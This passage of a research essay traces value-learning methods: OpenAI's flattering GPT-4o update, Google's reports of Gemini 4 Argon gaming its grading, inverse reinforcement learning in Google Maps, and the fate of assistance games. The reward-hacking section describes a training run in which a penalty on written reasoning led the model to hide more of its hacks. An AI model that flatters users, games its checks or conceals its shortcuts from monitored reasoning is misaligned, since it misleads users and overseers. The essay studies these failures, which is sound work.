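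The Model Spec also discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the update, but the updated model flattered users anyway. The use of a method in a major product therefore does not show that the method has given the model the intended values. OpenAI similarly wrote that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own", and promised to add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

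#### How closely it matches the older warning

Soares warned in 2015 that a powerful optimiser has no reason to protect anything its goal leaves out. OpenAI's flattering update fits this pattern. The company gave more influence to users' approval, a proxy for how well the model served them, and the two diverged. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses a definition of sycophancy that describes the same process, in which models "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without improving their answers.

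But the match is only partial. Soares was worried about a machine that discovers a strange solution no one has thought of, such as Hibbard's animatronic dolls. Flattery is one of the oldest ways to win approval, and OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk in GPT-4o. The model did nothing to keep its new behaviour, and the company could restore the old version within a day of deciding to, while Hibbard's machine would be far harder to stop. Several changes combined to cause the flattery, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, so even the contribution of the thumbs signal is uncertain.

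The episode fits the research on inconsistent people more closely. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up for a flattering answer, like a doughnut bought by Evans and colleagues' simulated diner, shows what pleased someone at the moment. A model trained to treat that approval as a reliable sign of what people value will produce more flattery.

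OpenAI wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", a conclusion similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's. Interpreting feedback means deciding which of people's choices are mistakes, and the feedback alone isn't enough to decide that.

### Models that try to game their grading

Rewards from automatic checks have a similar weakness, since they leave room for reward hacking. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included tests for it. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that the model had tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. Anca Dragan had helped introduce assistance games and the off-switch game ten years earlier.

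Google also described a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61 per cent, but features of its solutions that suggested hacking rose by 26 per cent. The share of its hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

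In a comparable run where the grading process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often. This suggests that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. The model's written reasoning had been a useful sign of what it was doing, and it became less useful under the penalty. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

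This case fits the older warning better than the flattering update, because the measured problem shrank while the real one appears to have grown. But the experiment was small, and Google described gaming in the finished product's training process as rare. Newer models may be better still. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December on findings that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

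### Inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps

IRL has had clearer practical success outside chat models. Ziebart and colleagues used it to model drivers' routes in 2008. Barnes and colleagues applied it to the world's roads in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Markus Wulfmeier, who worked on the Google Maps paper, later led the Google DeepMind experiments that used IRL to train language models.

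The road map in this problem has about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto another. The researchers know every road's predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and type, but not how much travellers care about each of these features. They infer this from anonymised trips taken with navigation switched on. If drivers regularly take a 12-minute route to avoid a 10-minute one with an unpaved lane, the algorithm gives the lane a penalty equivalent to more than two minutes of travel.

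#### Predicting a traveller's choices

Some earlier IRL methods assumed that travellers always take the best route, which requires little computation but fits real trips poorly. Others assumed that travellers are noisily rational, which is more realistic but requires much more computation on a map of this size. Barnes and colleagues combined these assumptions in an algorithm that treats travellers as noisily rational for the next few turns and then assumes that they take the best route for the rest of the journey. Setting the number of noisy turns to zero gives the best-route method, and making it unlimited gives the maximum entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues introduced.

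The baseline was a hand-designed system that used travel time and a set of penalties. Accuracy is the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took.

| Method | Accuracy for driving |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, hand-designed | 42.8% |
| Worldwide, new IRL method | 49.6% |
| Selected cities, hand-designed | 42.7% |
| Selected cities, IRL assuming the best route, flexible reward | 46.8% |
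| Selected cities, maximum entropy IRL, simple reward | 45.2% |
| Selected cities, maximum entropy IRL, flexible reward | 50.1% |
| Selected cities, new IRL method, flexible reward | 50.3% |

Barnes and colleagues report a relative improvement of 15.9 per cent worldwide. This was an increase of about 7 percentage points, and half of the recommended routes still differed somewhere from the real ones. Many of the differences were small, since the average overlap between the two routes rose only from 0.69 to 0.72. For two-wheeled vehicles, tested only in selected cities, accuracy rose by 24.1 per cent.

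The city results help explain the improvement. A more flexible reward function added about 5 points to the maximum entropy method, and the new algorithm added only 0.2 more, so its main benefit over maximum entropy was that it needed less computation. With the same flexible reward, the version that assumed people choose perfectly did 3.3 points worse than maximum entropy. Allowing for human error improved the results here, even with a formula that describes the errors crudely.

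#### Why it works for roads

IRL on road maps avoids several of the problems that make it unreliable elsewhere. Skalse and Abate's most worrying results concern small mistakes about the discount or about how the world responds to actions. Both mistakes are unlikely here, because the researchers did not discount later parts of a journey and a left turn always leads to the same road.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions can explain the same trips. For route planning this usually doesn't matter, because two reward functions that produce the same routes are equally useful to a traveller. But an assistant with wider powers would eventually face choices where those functions lead to different actions.

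A learned reward is also convenient for giving directions because Google can calculate the reward of every stretch of road once, store it, and run a fast search for the best route on each request. A policy learned directly would need a separate set of choices for each destination. On a small map with 1,000 stretches of road and 3 possible turns from each, a table of rewards needs 3,000 entries, while a table of policies for all the destinations needs 3 million.

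The goal is also narrow. The traveller has already stated the destination, so the algorithm only has to learn how people trade time against things like distance and road quality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for this kind of trade-off. Data are plentiful, and most mistakes delay the traveller by a few minutes. A driver who dislikes a suggestion can take another road.

Barnes and colleagues mentioned research on IRL in robotics and healthcare, but believed in 2023 that theirs was the largest published study of the method in a real-world setting. Even in this study, behaviour was an imperfect guide to preferences, because drivers who had never heard of a pleasant back road couldn't show that they would like it. The trips also came from people using navigation, so some drivers were probably following the app's advice, and the algorithm may have learned some of Google's earlier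 recommendations as human preferences.

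## What researchers and publication records say

Companies' documents can suggest that a method is missing from their products, but they can't show why researchers stopped working on it. Some of the researchers have explained why. The most detailed account comes from Lawrence Chan, first author of the 2019 paper on the assistive bandit, in which a robot helps someone who is still finding out what they like. Chan's 2026 review of the project covers its schedule, its rejections and what Chan now thinks of the results.

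### The history of one paper

Chan began the work in June 2017 as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student there, suggested the topic. In less than a week, Chan drafted a general version of the assistance game in which people learn their own reward function from experience, as someone might learn whether they like durian by eating it.

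Finding the robot's best policy was much harder. In the original game, the robot only has to consider what the human might want, but in Chan's version it also has to consider what the human might believe about their own tastes. If there are ten foods and the person either likes or dislikes each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of tastes. If we round the person's confidence that they like each food to the nearest 10 per cent, there are 11¹⁰ possible sets of beliefs, or about 26 billion.

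The standard programs of the time tracked such beliefs explicitly and could not handle this many. Chan instead used reinforcement learning to train a neural network with a memory, which could learn what to track. By the end of August 2017, this worked for slot machines and five simple kinds of simulated learner.

Publication took another 17 months. Chan submitted a rushed draft to a major machine learning conference, which rejected it in April 2018. The reviewers asked why such a general framework came with experiments mostly on slot machines, what readers should learn from it, and whether there were any theorems. Chan then dropped the general framework, proved some theorems about slot machines, and got the paper into a smaller conference on human-robot interaction. It went online in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

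Chan considers 19 months fairly typical for a student's first paper, but has doubts about narrowing the idea to slot machines. That made the paper publishable but removed most of what had made the original idea interesting. Chan still thinks the main point is right, that a robot should allow for people who are learning their own preferences. But the paper relied on the training algorithm to find a policy, so it doesn't show designers how to apply the point elsewhere.

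According to Chan, no one in AI safety has really built on the paper, mainly because assistance games never caught on. By 2022 the usual method was RLHF, which doesn't account for people's doubts about what they want. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and that as theory they were "just not very fruitful". The second criticism is more serious, because better algorithms could make the games easier to solve without making them more informative.

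### The objection from deep learning

Rohin Shah has given two reasons for not working on algorithms for assistance games. The algorithms need explicit probabilities over an enormous range of possible reward functions, and Shah expected researchers to build human-level AI before they had good techniques for this.

Shah's other reason is that nobody designs the machine's reasoning in deep learning. In older kinds of AI, a programmer could write one component that stores the possible goals, another that updates their probabilities, and a third that plans. In deep learning, the programmer writes a training procedure, which searches through a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well, and that program does the reasoning. Training constrains only what the program does on the training examples, and many different programs could behave the same way on those examples.

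Suppose an assistant learns to ask before it deletes a file. It might ask because it is unsure whether the user needs the file, or only because it has learned that asking earns a high score. The two programs behave identically until the assistant has to do something new, such as overwriting the only backup. A proof that the first program is safe does not show which one training has produced. Shah would have been more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI had seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

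Shah says researchers can combine assistance games with deep learning, because assistance games address what an AI system should do and deep learning is a way of getting it to do something. Shah had co-written a paper that combined the two, and objected when someone said Shah considered assistance games irrelevant to deep learning. Shah also counts the form of ChatGPT and its competitors as a successful prediction, since they behave more like assistants than like autonomous agents, but doubts that research on assistance games did much to bring this about. Shah now works mostly on getting systems to do what their designers intend.

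Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought with moderate confidence that assistance games were mostly irrelevant to deep learning. In a separate exchange, a critic argued that nearly all of the difficulty lies in the rule for inferring values from behaviour, which the assistance game doesn't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem exposes the same gap. Shah compared the assistance game to the rocket equation, which is worth having even though it leaves most of the work of reaching the Moon undone. The critic replied that the rocket equation did far more than 5 per cent of the conceptual work, and assistance games probably less than 1 per cent. No one can measure these percentages, but they show how widely people disagree about whether defining a problem well counts as progress towards solving it.

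### The case for continuing

The AssistanceZero experiment, by Russell, Dragan and others, partly addresses Shah's first reason. Its network estimates a probability for each block type at each position, 11,000 numbers in all, instead of listing every possible house. This works for houses because each block is right or wrong on its own. What someone wants from a course of medical treatment is harder to split into parts that can be judged separately. The experiment does little to address Shah's second reason, since no one tested whether the assistant would stay unsure in situations unlike its practice games.

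Russell disagrees with Shah about where AI is going. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a 2024 talk to other safety researchers, Russell said that large language models "may be a detour" on the way to general AI. He also called it a fundamental mistake to train machines to imitate people, because people pursue goals and a machine that imitates them is likely to acquire those goals and pursue them for itself. His example was a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made much the same objection to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2016.

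Russell was pleased that assistance games had reached Minecraft, but said they were not ready to replace ChatGPT or Gemini. He said researchers still had to understand how real people depart from rationality, how to stop machines from satisfying people's preferences by changing them, and what happens when there are many people and many machines. He suspected that machines helping the same people would cooperate, but no one had proved it.

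Russell explains the success of other methods by saying that companies chose the wrong technology. He asked the audience to imagine an aviation industry that breeds larger and larger birds. When the regulator points out that the birds eat their passengers, the breeders lobby to get rid of the regulations. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Russell as saying he believes the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. This commercial pressure could explain why companies ignored assistance games. It is a weaker explanation for academics such as Chan, who had no product to sell.

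Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that language models were reaching their limits, and that the next generation of AI would use them as one component alongside classical algorithms that search systematically through possible steps of reasoning. If he is right, AI would be moving towards the kind of system Shah thought assistance games were suited to. But in current reasoning models a trained network still does most of the reasoning, so nobody has designed the part that would need to represent uncertainty about the goal. Language models have also continued to improve quickly, so they look less like a detour than they did in 2024.

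### Where the researchers went

Most of the people behind the proposals of the 2010s still work on related problems, though often with different tools. Hadfield-Menell was about to leave Berkeley for an assistant professorship at MIT when Filan (2021) interviewed him about assistance games. He still describes his research in terms of these games in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an undated profile from the fellowship programme that supports him. He calls a robot safe if having it on the team is no worse than having no robot, and beneficial if it is a good teammate. His fellowship project is about AI systems that manipulate people, a problem the 2016 game leaves out. When the profile was written, he was preparing human-subject studies of recommendation systems.

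Dragan's work has moved closer to deployed systems, and in October 2026 Dragan co-wrote Google's account of how it made Gemini 4 Argon safe. Chan later published with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Scheutz was still publishing on explicit norms in 2025 and 2026, and the systems tested now include language models.

Brent Harrison, now at the University of Kentucky, is still using *Goofus and Gallant*. Harrison's 2024 slides for an ethics workshop, *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, list "black and white morality" as a problem with extracting morals from comics. A label of good or bad does not identify which value is at stake. To address this, Harrison gives a language model a description of the scene, the action, and whether the action follows or breaks a norm. From a list with entries such as "be curious" and "be capable", the model picks at least two values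 that the action best represents and explains each choice. It can propose a new value if none fits. In one example, Gallant cheerfully changes plans to suit a friend, and the model's explanation mentions courtesy and respect for the friend's feelings.

This approach keeps the stories but uses a language model to read the scene, so Harrison no longer needs Quixote's unreliable matching of sentences to actions.

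Riedl explained the appeal of stories in a question-and-answer session for the games company Hidden Door in about 2022. People follow most everyday norms by habit and seldom write about them, he said, so little text records ordinary behaviour, but stories contain many small examples that a program might be able to collect. Eriksson and colleagues' later results on talking fit this account. An undated Georgia Tech profile, *Mark Riedl, human-centered artificial intelligence expert*, still lists teaching virtual agents to behave safely among his recent work, along with story generation and explainable AI.

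### Citations

Scopus, a database of academic publications, records 57 citations of the 2016 Georgia Tech paper on learning values from stories, and 23 of the later paper in which Frazier and colleagues trained classifiers on the comic strip. These counts are modest for a subject that has grown so much, which suggests that few researchers built on the procedures. But citations are a poor measure of the influence of the idea behind them, because a company can rely on it without anyone there having read the papers.

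The 2016 paper on assistance games has had much more influence on other researchers. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and analysed 85 of them in full. They call the assistance-game paper influential and take its prominence in the papers they read as a sign that the field has concentrated on learning rewards and neglected the question of which values to learn. Their search covered only English-language computer science and ended in November 2023, so it missed the years in which language models changed the field most.

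McKinlay and colleagues also identify this paper as the source of the view that alignment means getting the objectives of people and machines to match. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had offered the game as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem", and researchers can cite a definition without solving the game. Researchers commonly cite work without using its methods. For example, about a quarter of the 172 papers cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on superintelligence often serves to explain why alignment matters.

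Citation counts can also miss influence. Chan's bandit paper is one of the clearest descendants of the 2016 paper on the assistance game, but Chan says the published version never mentions the game, and attributes this to an overreaction to the reviewers.

Recognition also doesn't guarantee that people have understood a result. In the off-switch game, a machine that is unsure enough of the goal can have good reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes, but the introduction to Hadfield-Menell's fellowship profile says that the only solution is to convince the machine that the human is perfectly rational. AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), which announces a $25,000 prize for Russell, says that machines that solve assistance games "are provably beneficial to humans". When Russell made this claim in the 2024 talk, he added "under certain assumptions".

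### Surveys of current research

The 2025 Shallow Review, an annual review of technical AI safety, lists five papers under *Assistance games, assistive agents*, its entry for this subject. It lists 16 for methods that adjust models after pretraining, 11 for written specifications and constitutions, and 44 for one technique for interpreting what happens inside a network. It also estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at the large companies, work on improving models by adjusting their outputs.

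Even five is a generous count, because two of the papers are about empowerment, which doesn't involve inferring a goal. Only AssistanceZero and the paper on hiding information are clearly about assistance games in the original sense. The community is also small, since Dragan is an author of three of the five papers and Russell of two.

The review's compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. After publication, a reader from the research company AE Studio reported that three titles in another entry matched no real papers or posts, and suspected a language model had invented them. Most of the titles in the assistance-game entry are certainly real, but the totals are best treated as rough.

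A 2025 taxonomy of AI safety research lists inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF and Constitutional AI as examples of teaching models human objectives. It doesn't mention assistance games, although its author was a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, where many of the ideas originated. The author called it a rough attempt that probably favoured familiar topics, so the omission doesn't prove much. Still, assistance games were probably no longer central to most people's work there. Shah had the impression, as an outsider, that many of the centre's graduate students were concentrating on neural networks.

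### Comparing the explanations

The amount of computation required, which Malik and colleagues set out to reduce in 2018, explains why the early experiments were so small. It can't fully explain the lack of follow-up work, because Chan found a workaround for the bandit problem within three months and no one built on it. AssistanceZero made much larger games practical in 2025. If computation was the only obstacle, research would be expected to grow after that, but the period covered by the Shallow Review ended that November, too early to show whether it did. Several theoretical papers followed in 2026, one of them co-written by Russell.

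RLHF required fewer resources than assistance games and was available almost from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues published their work on comparing clips in June 2017, the month Chan's internship began. When OpenAI applied the method to language models, it worked well enough to sell. The timing of companies' decisions is consistent with RLHF having displaced assistance games, though Chan says assistance games never had much of a following, so RLHF may have taken over from an approach that was already weak.

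The records cannot show whether the success of this rival or Shah's argument about deep learning is the better explanation, because under either one we would expect researchers to move to RLHF as language models improved, and many did. Experiments could help distinguish the two. CollabLLM and similar projects already give a language model a hidden goal to discover and a reason to ask questions. If developers adopt such training once it is cheap, poor fit was probably not the main obstacle. If the trained models ask good questions in practice but ignore doubts about the goal in unfamiliar situations, Shah's argument will look stronger.

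A general lack of money is easier to rule out. Hadfield-Menell has a fellowship, the US National Science Foundation funded the work on the comic strip, and Riedl's supporters include the US military, Google, Meta and Amazon. These grants do not show how much money was available for assistance games or story learning in particular. Jobs may have mattered more, because a student who could train large models had far more potential employers than one who could solve small games exactly. Shah also thought that work on the rule connecting behaviour to values was especially hard in academia. But companies hired people for RLHF because it was useful, so the job market probably reinforced the change more than it started it.

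Chan's complaint about theory is the hardest to check. Researchers have proved many theorems since 2019, including results on hidden information and the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees, but the number of theorems doesn't show whether they help anyone build a better assistant. No published account of how companies train their models gives any of these results as a reason for a design decision. These accounts leave out so much, however, that this is only weak support for Chan.

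Hindsight affects all of this testimony. Chan wrote in 2026, knowing which method had won, and admits that it is hard not to be too critical of earlier work. The conference reviews are less affected, because the reviewers questioned the paper's practical value in 2018, before GPT-2 existed, but we know their comments only through Chan. The winning method had also once looked poor. When Riedl wrote in 2016 that neural networks had not done well at generating stories, anyone reviewing that line of research would have had good reasons to recommend giving it up.
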